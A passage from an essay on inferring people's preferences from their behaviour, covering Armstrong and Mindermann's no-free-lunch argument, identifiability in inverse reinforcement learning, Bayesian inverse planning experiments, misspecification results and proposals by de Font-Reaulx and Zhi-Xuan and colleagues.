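Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to define manipulation. An AI overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. If a company's advertisements bring the short-sighted smoker back to cigarettes, the company has overridden her reward function. But another compatible pair describes her as rational, with a reward function that favours smoking whenever she has seen the advertisements, and on that description the company has helped her. An observer has to choose between the pairs before using the definition to decide whether the company manipulated her.

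### The complexity argument

The first theorem is unsurprising, since it allows any planner at all. Armstrong and Mindermann's more original claim is that a preference for simple pairs doesn't exclude the absurd ones. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. Then they consider three degenerate pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

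1. The habitual planner for $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything. She cares about nothing and simply follows her policy.
2. A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. She does everything for the sake of doing exactly that.
3. The second pair with both signs reversed. She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for whatever $\pi$ does.

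Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$. A program that contains it can produce $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, which needs only a little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. And a program that contains $\pi$ can build each degenerate pair with a little more code. So for every compatible pair,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \leq K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest pairs that yield the policy, or very close to them.

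The same method works for reversing signs. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. So whatever the right account of the smoker is, one that gives her exactly the opposite preferences also fits her behaviour and is almost as simple.

The length of the extra code depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of the smoker is the single character "0" and any other account takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which it takes little code to change a sign or find the largest number in a list. Nobody has a general theory of which languages are reasonable, but ordinary ones meet this condition.

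Even so, simplicity would lead an observer to a degenerate pair only if the reasonable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about people's mistakes, were more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments that it is. One is that a reasonable pair must contain the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, looking at the last digits of their own social security numbers changed the prices people offered for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include such details, but the zero-reward pair doesn't, because it counts nothing as a bias.

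Judgements about mistakes also vary in ways that the policy doesn't determine. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, but none of their proposals has won general acceptance.

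Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Also counting a program's running time would penalise the second degenerate pair, because its greedy planner has to check every action against the policy, but a slightly longer planner could recognise this reward function and run the policy directly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that combines the first in half of all situations with the second in the rest.

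### The ambiguity that remains when the planner is known

Ng and Russell faced a milder ambiguity, because in their problem the observer already knows the planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how large this ambiguity is for several planners. Someone who plans with a known kind of noise reveals more than someone who plans perfectly, because the frequencies of her actions show how much she prefers one to another. For the two most common noisy planners, only two kinds of change to the reward function remain undetectable.

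The first is potential shaping, which works like a deposit. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, pay the agent that amount (discounted by $\gamma$) when it enters the state, and take the amount back when it leaves:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over time the added terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no action can affect. Suppose the smoker gets 1 for each cigarette and 0 for each evening without one, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If we set $\Phi$ at 10 for having just smoked and 0 for having gone without, the new reward function gives her 10 for a cigarette after an evening without one, 0 for a cigarette after an evening with one, and −10 for stopping. The first reward function fits someone who enjoys every cigarette, and the second fits someone who gets nothing from continuing but suffers when she stops. An observer can't tell from the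 policy which one is hers, but an AI that maximises either will do the same thing, as long as circumstances don't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no better estimation method could remove this ambiguity, since both reward functions generate identical data.

The second undetectable change concerns uncertain outcomes. A policy reveals only the average reward an action brings. If one cigarette in ten makes the smoker cough, an average reward of 1 could mean that she gets 1 every time, or 2 without a cough and −8 with one. If she switched to a brand that always made her cough, the first reward function would favour smoking and the second would favour stopping. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions, and probabilities change in enough states, a learned reward function may give no guidance.

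This ambiguity often does no harm. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many researchers could ignore it because all the reward functions that fitted their data served their purpose equally well, but that problems appeared when others transferred a learned reward function to a new environment. Observing people in different circumstances helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that what an algorithm learns will transfer if the environments differ in the right way, even if the reward function remains partly unknown.

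Observing a person in more environments won't resolve the ambiguity between planners, however, because the person may plan badly in all of them. Changing the assumed planner doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents who, like the short-sighted smoker, don't discount the future exponentially, but it still assumes a particular planner.

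Two recent methods need less than a full description of the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses only people who fall short of the best policy, but the researcher must set an upper limit on how much each person could be losing. For the smoker's evening, a limit of 0.5 would exclude the short-sighted pair, on which she loses 0.8. A limit of 0.9 would allow that pair but exclude the reward-minimising one, on which she loses 1. The researcher must therefore choose the limit before finding out what she wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns how behaviour relates to rewards from examples already labelled with rewards, so someone must first know what the people in those examples want.

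### Objections

NIPS published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and posted three reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer objected that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans. The reviewer added that everyone already knew reward functions were ambiguous, and that existing methods performed well enough anyway. The theorems don't depend on how humans behave, so an experiment couldn't refute them, although it could bear on whether the reasonable pair is complex. Existing methods may be good enough for programs that only imitate people, but not for an AI that is supposed to correct their mistakes.

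Another reviewer thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the draft hadn't justified its assumption that the reasonable pair is complex even given the policy. This reviewer raised the score after reading the authors' explanation, but still advised them to put the emphasis on simplicity. The published article calls the claim about the reasonable pair a conjecture.

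The same reviewer worried that the constant $c$ might be large, which affects how strong the argument is. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a theory's initial probability for each extra bit in its program. If reversing the signs took ten extra bits, the original pair would start out about a thousand times more probable than its reverse. Favouring simplicity might then be quite good at ruling out a complete reversal. But this advantage would depend on the programming language, and it wouldn't help against the second degenerate pair, because that pair doesn't involve a reversal.

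A deeper objection is that the reasonable pair might be the simplest way to produce the policy. Each degenerate pair has to contain the policy in some form, and the shortest program for the smoker's policy could be one that represents what she wants and how she pursues it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The formal results don't rule this out, and showing that the reasonable pair is very complex wouldn't either, because the policy is very complex too.

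The evidence that people disagree is more persuasive. If Americans and Indians attribute different aims and mistakes to the same person, at most one of their accounts can be the simplest, so at least one group isn't judging by simplicity. The shortest description of what a brain does also probably wouldn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann haven't proved it.

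Physicists too can invent absurd theories that fit all their data, which might suggest that the argument proves too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of tiny invisible angels who push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels because both theories make the same predictions, so the choice makes no practical difference. Two accounts of the smoker can also make the same predictions, but it matters which one an AI uses, because it will buy her cigarettes under one and hide them under the other.

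An approximately correct planner might be good enough if we could recognise one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and these errors shrank as the model improved. But we can't use predictive accuracy to tell which planner is closer to the truth, because every compatible pair predicts the smoker's behaviour perfectly.

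### Can folk psychology supply the missing assumptions?

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions*, a post that develops the idea, defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs with the same policy. No observation of behaviour could show that such an assumption is true, so the post treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants. A functionalist can offer a definition of this kind, in which the correct pair would be the one whose reward function best fills the role that folk psychology gives to desire.

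We can write the planner-reward account of a person as a Ramsey sentence with a single clause:

$$\exists p\; \exists R\; [\,p(R) = \pi\,]$$

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a single clause of folk psychology, that some way of planning and some reward function together produce what a person does. The theorem shows that this clause isn't enough to identify what someone wants. Folk psychology has many more clauses, which connect desires with bodily needs, feelings, beliefs and speech, and the theorem leaves open whether these would be enough.

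Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal resembles the permutation problem for Jackson and Pettit's definition of "right", though they don't make the comparison themselves. In the permutation problem, two moral words with the same connections can exchange the properties they refer to. In both cases a theory connects two unknown things mainly with each other, so we can change both at once and every clause remains true. The reversal has worse consequences, because exchanging "cruel" and "unfair" still leaves both kinds of act wrong, while reversing the signs turns everything a person wants into something she wants to avoid. Both problems need a similar remedy, which is to add clauses that connect one of the unknowns with something else.

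Speech is the obvious candidate, because people who sincerely say that they want something usually do. If the smoker's "I want to stop" is sincere, her reward function favours going without, which excludes the rational pair in the table but not the reward-minimising one. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. If we trust her, she prefers the sword. But she could still be completely anti-rational, wanting both the sword and to lie about it, and telling the truth only because she does the opposite of whatever would serve her aims.

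The clause that people usually try to get what they want helps to settle which planner she has. If she also works to get the sword, the simplest explanation is that she is rational both when she acts and when she speaks, since a planner that is rational about one and anti-rational about the other takes more code. Simplicity becomes useful again once we assume that her words are accurate.

The smoker's efforts are harder to interpret. She buys nicotine patches in the mornings, which cost money now and help only later. The short-sighted planner in the table would never buy them, so we need a planner that considers later effects in the morning but is short-sighted in the evening. But she also walks to the shop in the rain for cigarettes. To conclude that she wants to stop, we have to give more weight to her efforts to change her later behaviour than to her efforts to get a cigarette. This weighting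 resembles Lewis's view that valuing is desiring to desire, and it needs its own defence.

We could also rely on ordinary regret. People tend to feel it when they have chosen something they wanted less, and the smoker often wakes up cursing the night before. To use this, we must assume that her feeling is real and that it reflects what she wants. *Normative assumptions* acknowledges that this depends on context, since people hide their disappointment from a relative who has just given them a present. A rule that listed all the exceptions would be complicated, so simplicity would be less useful. A comment on the post imagines someone who regrets every choice she makes, so that we could learn nothing about her preferences from her regret.

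All three clauses contain words from folk psychology, such as "sincerely", "try" and "regret". If we define these words by their roles as well, we can also swap sincerity with deceit, trying with avoiding, and regret with relief, and the three clauses will still fit what people do. To rule out the reversed account, we need some clauses that connect desires with things we can describe without psychological words. For example, people who haven't eaten for a day usually want food, and people whose hands are on a hot stove usually want to take them off. The reversed account conflicts with the first example because it implies that people who haven't eaten for a day usually want to starve.

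A functionalist can say that clauses like these are true because they are part of what "want" means. Someone who insisted that people usually want to starve when they are hungry would be using the word in a different sense. These assumptions don't seem to be ethical, although Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's view that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". What the smoker wants is a fact about her, and whether an AI ought to serve it is a separate question. But a clause is normative if it refers to what it would be *rational* to want, or to what people *ought* to want, as Lewis's first version of charity does. A definition that needs such a clause will fail the circularity test unless someone can explain its normative word in other terms.

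Clauses about hunger and burns can exclude a complete reversal, but they help much less in deciding whether a particular habit is a preference or a mistake. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, notes that paying more for something after seeing a high number has much the same form as paying more for chocolate that tastes better. Most people call the first a bias and the second a preference, and clauses about hunger don't explain why.

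He hopes that researchers could label a few examples of biases and preferences, and that an algorithm could then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. But he thinks biases and preferences may be too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. The algorithm would then need to know roughly what a preference is before it could learn about preferences from psychology papers, because those papers are written for readers who already know. Without that knowledge, it could treat the papers as just more human behaviour to predict.

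In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone's preferences stay the same but her actions and her approval differ, a bias must have affected at least one of them. The smoker lights up every evening, but would approve if an AI offered to hide her cigarettes. This reveals a bias only if we assume her preferences are the same when she approves as when she acts. Even then, it doesn't show whether craving has distorted her actions or politeness has distorted her approval, because the woman who enjoys smoking and tells doctors what they like to hear would approve of the offer too.

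## Experiments that infer a person's aims and mistakes together

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't work out what someone wants without assumptions about the mistakes she makes, but their proof doesn't establish which assumptions to make. Two years earlier, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had written a theory of temptation and false belief into an inference program. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and warn that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values.

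### Bayesian inverse planning

These experiments use Bayesian inverse planning, a method that comes from work by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum on how people understand each other's actions. Researchers write a program that simulates how a person with given beliefs, desires and biases would act. They then reason backwards from what someone did to the beliefs, desires and biases that probably caused it.

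These experiments start with a prior, which gives each combination of beliefs, desires and biases a probability before the observer has seen the person do anything. The prior has to include beliefs because the same action can express different desires. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a misread label is the better explanation.

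The researchers also need a model of choice. Evans and colleagues assume that the probability of an action $a$ rises with its expected utility $\mathrm{EU}(a)$:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(a)}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and the larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably she picks the best option. Finally, the researchers update the prior on her actions by Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ stands for one combination of beliefs, desires and biases, then

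$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Evans and colleagues represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Someone with $k = 1$ prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the \$100 instead. The exponential discounting ordinarily used in reinforcement learning does not produce this reversal.

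The smoker might do something similar. Suppose that every Sunday she can promise her friends not to smoke on Thursday evening, but she can still break the promise on Thursday. Smoking is worth 10 to her that evening, and going without is worth 18 the next morning. On Sunday, with $k = 1$, smoking counts for 10/5 = 2 and going without for 18/6 = 3, so she is inclined to promise. On Thursday, smoking counts for 10 and going without for 18/2 = 9, so she is inclined to smoke. The option she favours is ahead by 1 on both days, so if $\alpha = 1$, she takes it with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73.

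An observer compares this account with two others in which she doesn't discount. In one she is a contented smoker who always finds smoking better by 1, and in the other she is a determined quitter who always finds going without better by 1. The observer thinks the three accounts equally likely, and then sees her promise on Sunday and smoke on Thursday.

| Account of the smoker | Prior | Chance of promising | Chance of smoking | Chance of both | Posterior |
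|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, wants to stop | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Contented | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Determined to stop | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the chance of both actions divided by that column's sum. If she does the same for three weeks, the probability that she is short-sighted and wants to stop rises to 0.91.

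Whether this solves the doctor's problem depends on which accounts the observer considers. Suppose we add a fourth account, in which the woman doesn't discount and enjoys both making good resolutions and smoking, each by a margin of 1. She also promises with probability 0.73 and smokes with probability 0.73. If all four accounts start out equally likely, the probability that the smoker wants to stop can't rise above one half, however many weeks the observer watches. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem because their model attaches rewards to places to eat and not to resolutions. That restriction is sensible, but they didn't learn it from anyone's behaviour.

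### Doughnuts on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues tested their program on cartoon figures who walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. The program infers that she is either very erratic or "Naive", meaning that she didn't foresee being tempted. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program can explain her choice if she is "Sophisticated", meaning that she foresees the temptation and plans around it.

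In the first of three experiments, 120 people saw one of these walks after two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations, and the highest rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, people saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a walk like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. Some suggested that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The program's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants' in each case. In both rankings, false beliefs and plain preferences came above temptation, which explains the walks only if the café is better than the doughnuts by just the right amount.

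In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of the participants, 27 (54%) said she preferred the café. This is close to the program's figure, but it is also hard to distinguish from an even split, and the share of people who give an answer does not measure one observer's confidence in it. The explanations in the first two experiments are better evidence that the program's reasoning resembles people's.

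Alice is a drawing, so nobody can check what she really prefers. The experiments instead test whether the program agrees with ordinary people's judgements, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work. A functionalist who defines desire by folk psychology will be less troubled by this, because on that view ordinary judgements are good evidence of what the word "desire" refers to.

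The program allows two people who act alike to want different things, as the behaviour test requires, though only the prior distinguishes them. It also contains no normative words. But Evans and colleagues identify Alice's preference with her undiscounted utility, the value she would give each lunch if she didn't favour the present. They took hyperbolic discounting from psychology and economics, where it describes what people choose. It doesn't follow that Alice knows what she values when she is at her front door rather than at the shop window. Someone who lives for the moment might say that the walk to the café was the mistake. For the program's answer to count as Alice's values, someone has to defend using undiscounted utility without relying on an unexplained idea of rational patience.

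### Learning the bias from data

A theory of temptation doesn't explain mistakes that have other causes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, then misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An AI that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

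Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. To find out what someone wanted, they held the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network's policy matched hers. They still had to assume that a person plans the same way on similar maps. In one version, they also assumed they knew her rewards on some of the maps. In another, they assumed her planning was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

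The experiments used simulated people so that the researchers would know the right answers. There were six kinds, one optimal and five with biases such as overconfidence, and each was simulated with and without random noise. The table shows how well a machine would do if it pursued the rewards each method inferred, as a share of the best possible result, averaged over all twelve cases.

| Assumption about the planner | Average share of possible reward |
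|---|---|
| Optimal | 67% |
| Noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned from maps with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one. However, all five methods used the neural network, which plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choice, the result for an optimal person rose from 87% to 98%. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones for all five biased people without noise, despite ignoring their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning. This conclusion is too pessimistic about people whose choices are noisy, since the exact planner scored only 9% for someone who was optimal apart from noise, while the planner learned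 from known rewards scored 91%.

In the last row of the table, where the person is optimal, the network without a starting point predicted 72% of her actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the one that started from an optimal planner. Yet a machine that pursued the rewards inferred by the first network would have achieved almost nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect this.

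The other version worked because Shah and colleagues assumed that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which they could not have learned from the data. This assumption is close to Lewis's principle that someone's beliefs and desires should give her good reasons for what she does. The version with known rewards needs even more human input, because someone has to say what the demonstrator wanted on thousands of maps. That may be a good way to train a machine, but it can't explain what it is to want something.

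### How much an error in the theory matters

No psychological theory will be exactly right, so researchers need to know how wrong a theory can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies an observer who is wrong about which options the person had. If a shopper couldn't really judge the cheaper of two packages, a robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the option she picked is the worst one, by her true reward, of those the robot thinks she had, and the robot moves towards the opposite of what she wants.

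Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the standard models of choice still allow an observer to infer a usable reward. An observer who assumes noisy choice will infer a reward that recommends the right actions even if he has the wrong formula for the noise, provided that the person takes the best actions more often than any others. This does not hold for an observer who assumes perfect choice. The result also does not cover the smoker who wants to stop, because she most often takes the action she regards as a mistake.

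Errors about discounting are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, a standard method can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

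The proof uses potential shaping, the change to a reward function that works like a deposit. Suppose someone can go home directly or stop at a park on the way, and we add 900 to her reward for arriving at the park and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the change cancels out, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether it belongs in her reward function. If her discount factor is actually 0.91, the change makes the park worse by 10, which reverses her preference if the park was really better by 5. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if both amounts are larger.

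Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the reward, but their example requires someone whose behaviour deviates at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Under stronger assumptions they prove a reassuring bound. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one and $D$ the average error in the observer's predictions of her choices, then

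$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $c$ is larger the more sharply her actions single out one reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. The main assumption, called log-concavity, is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes her less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues admit that this fails even in some simple navigation problems.

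They also tested the idea on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed good piloting inferred the wrong location. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made the observer's model more like the players.

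The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and in their game the only thing to learn is the position of the pad, which is one number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with enormous deposits that nobody would attribute to a person. They point out that their negative results may not hold if we restrict the possible rewards, as long as the true one is still among them. So we can still infer what people want using a slightly wrong theory of their mistakes if we already know roughly what they might want. We know this about players of Lunar Lander because someone told them to land on the pad, but nobody has supplied a list of what a person might want over a whole life.

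A bias that we understand can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone choosing between two rewards close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so we can't tell from her behaviour which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can tell which she prefers.

### Psychology from language models

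In all these experiments, researchers wrote down the possible aims and biases by hand. By 2024, some groups had begun to use language models for part of this work. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates how likely she would be to take each action under each one. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates. To compare the method with exact Bayesian inference, the researchers gave both the same list of hypotheses. *AutoToM* (2025) can handle different sets of mental states, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, whereas earlier programs of this type used a fixed set and worked for only a few kinds of problem. A language model estimates each probability that the calculation needs.

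This partly answers Armstrong's worry that an algorithm would treat psychology papers as just more behaviour to predict. A language model does learn from such papers by predicting text, but researchers can then use the model to estimate how likely a tempted person is to go into the doughnut shop, and use that estimate as part of a theory. The model would presumably give a low probability to the woman who loves resolutions and cigarettes equally, because people seldom describe anyone like that. The psychological theory then comes from everyone who wrote the training text, so it is something like a recorded folk psychology. It is still an assumption that the person's own behaviour can't confirm, and researchers can no longer inspect it directly as they could the formula $1/(1+kd)$.

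A language model may also be poor at predicting people's mistakes. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave language models a task in which people's own knowledge usually distorts their judgement of what someone else believes. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 100%. Yongsatianchot suggests that models without human biases may be worse at modelling human behaviour. However, a psychologist who avoids a bias can still predict it in others, so a better test for inverse planning would ask the model what a typical person would answer.

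Other recent work keeps the hand-written theory. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a program that learns from a human teacher and estimates when one of two known biases has misled the teacher about what the program believes. It then gives feedback to correct the misunderstanding. In an in-person study, the feedback led to more informative teaching, and participants found it more helpful than feedback from simpler programs. But the researchers chose both biases, and they acknowledge that people have many more and that the calculations are too slow for complex tasks.

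*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language models, fitting preferences and decision errors together to the models' choices. The joint fit predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on their intended preferences, and better than fitting only the preferences or only the noise. This is good evidence that both parts help with prediction, but weaker evidence that the fitted preferences are the models' real ones, since in Shah and colleagues' experiments a better predictor could be a much worse guide to what someone wanted.

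### Values inferred from other values

Even with a perfect theory of people's mistakes, an AI couldn't infer most of what they care about from their behaviour, because they never have occasion to act on it. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one. Statistics about other people help with music recommendations, but they are less useful for someone's personal circumstances and useless for events that have never happened. If an AI becomes powerful enough to cause new kinds of catastrophe, it will need to know beforehand what people think of them.

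His solution starts from the fact that people solve this problem all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin surely values. Many values are instrumental like this. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. An observer who knows that she wants to avoid flu and believes vaccines work can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and one who sees her at the clinic can infer that she wants to avoid flu and believes vaccines work.

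De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts. The value of an outcome $o$ to someone is how she would judge it if she encountered it, and he calculates this as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value that $o$ has for her in itself, and the sum runs over the outcomes $x_i$ that she thinks $o$ would affect. In its simple form, his expression for the impact on one outcome $x$ reduces to

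$$\mathrm{Impact}(o, x) = [V(x) - V(\text{not } x)] \times [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)],$$

which is how much she cares about $x$ multiplied by how much more likely she thinks $o$ would make it. Suppose Miriam rates flu at −100 and its absence at 0, and thinks vaccination would lower her risk from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 100 × 0.3 = 30 to her. If she learned that she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

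An inverse reinforcement learning program that observed Miriam might assign a positive reward to being vaccinated. A machine that maximized this reward would keep arranging injections after she became immune. De Font-Reaulx attributes this mistake to the habit of representing values as utility functions, which can record that she prefers being vaccinated but not that she prefers it because she wants to avoid flu.

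If the formula's list of outcomes includes both flu and missing a week's work through flu, the formula counts the lost week twice, because $V$ of having flu already includes it. The list should therefore contain only the immediate effects of $o$. A more serious problem is that inferring values from other values is ambiguous in the same way as inferring them from behaviour. Miriam may have gone to the clinic to please her mother or to keep her job. To choose between these explanations, an observer needs to know her beliefs and something about her basic values, and the formula takes both as given.

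De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the claim that people compute expected values in this way. Even if they do, the values they compute may not be consistent. By the formula, a smoker who knows the risks and hates the thought of illness should put a low value on smoking. Perhaps she does when she thinks about it calmly, but in the evening she seems to value it highly. The model is most convincing where people's wants follow from their beliefs and more basic wants, as with scorpions and catastrophes, and those may be the cases that matter most for safety.

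On this account, two women could act alike in every situation and still differ in what they want for its own sake, so the account passes the behaviour test. It also comes close to passing the circularity test. "Rational" here means only that people value things for their expected effects, which the formula states without a normative word. The account doesn't explain $r$, our capacity to evaluate experiences as positive or negative, which de Font-Reaulx leaves to psychology. The theory comes from decision theory and neuroscience, and ordinary people would recognise most of it.

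He leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if she values smoking only because she wrongly thinks it harmless. In his model, we could keep her basic values, replace her false beliefs with true ones and recalculate $V$. But more accurate inference could not settle whether an AI should serve the old values or the recalculated ones.

### Standards in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who has also worked on inverse planning, wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. The paper criticises the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should be aligned with people's preferences.

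They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind a person's choices. Someone may refuse a profitable deal because it would be unfair or disloyal, and a utility function records the refusal without the reason. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's complaint, but the missing reasons need not be instrumental, so his formula wouldn't supply them. They also argue that some values are incommensurable. A woman may be unable to rank a career in nursing against one in music. If she were merely indifferent, a slightly higher salary for nurses would decide her choice, but often it doesn't. A single utility function can't represent this, because it must rank any two options or treat them as equal.

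A defender of utility functions can reply that we could represent a person by several of them, and say that she prefers one option to another only if all of them agree. This handles incommensurability quite well, though it gives up the single function that most value learning tries to find. They can also reply that someone with gaps in her preferences could accept a series of trades that leave her worse off. But she can avoid this by refusing to settle for anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so it isn't clear that the gaps make her irrational. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors add that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. For example, a sadist can consistently maximise expected utility.

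They conclude that an AI system should instead meet normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. We already judge doctors and lawyers this way. A good doctor does more than carry out her patients' wishes, and she doesn't need to work out their complete utility functions before treating them. Similarly, an assistant might buy cigarettes if the smoker asks for them, remind her of her plan to stop if she has asked it to, and never hide the packet without her permission. It could follow these rules without deciding whether she is short-sighted or contented.

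The proposal doesn't remove the need to infer what people want. An assistant that took every request literally would be a bad assistant, so the standards for a good one will refer to the user's aims and mistakes. If a user says "don't let me buy any this week" on Sunday and "buy me some" on Thursday, a rule about respecting her wishes doesn't determine which wish to respect. The people who negotiate the standard could decide that the earlier instruction takes priority, or that the later one does, and either rule might be workable.

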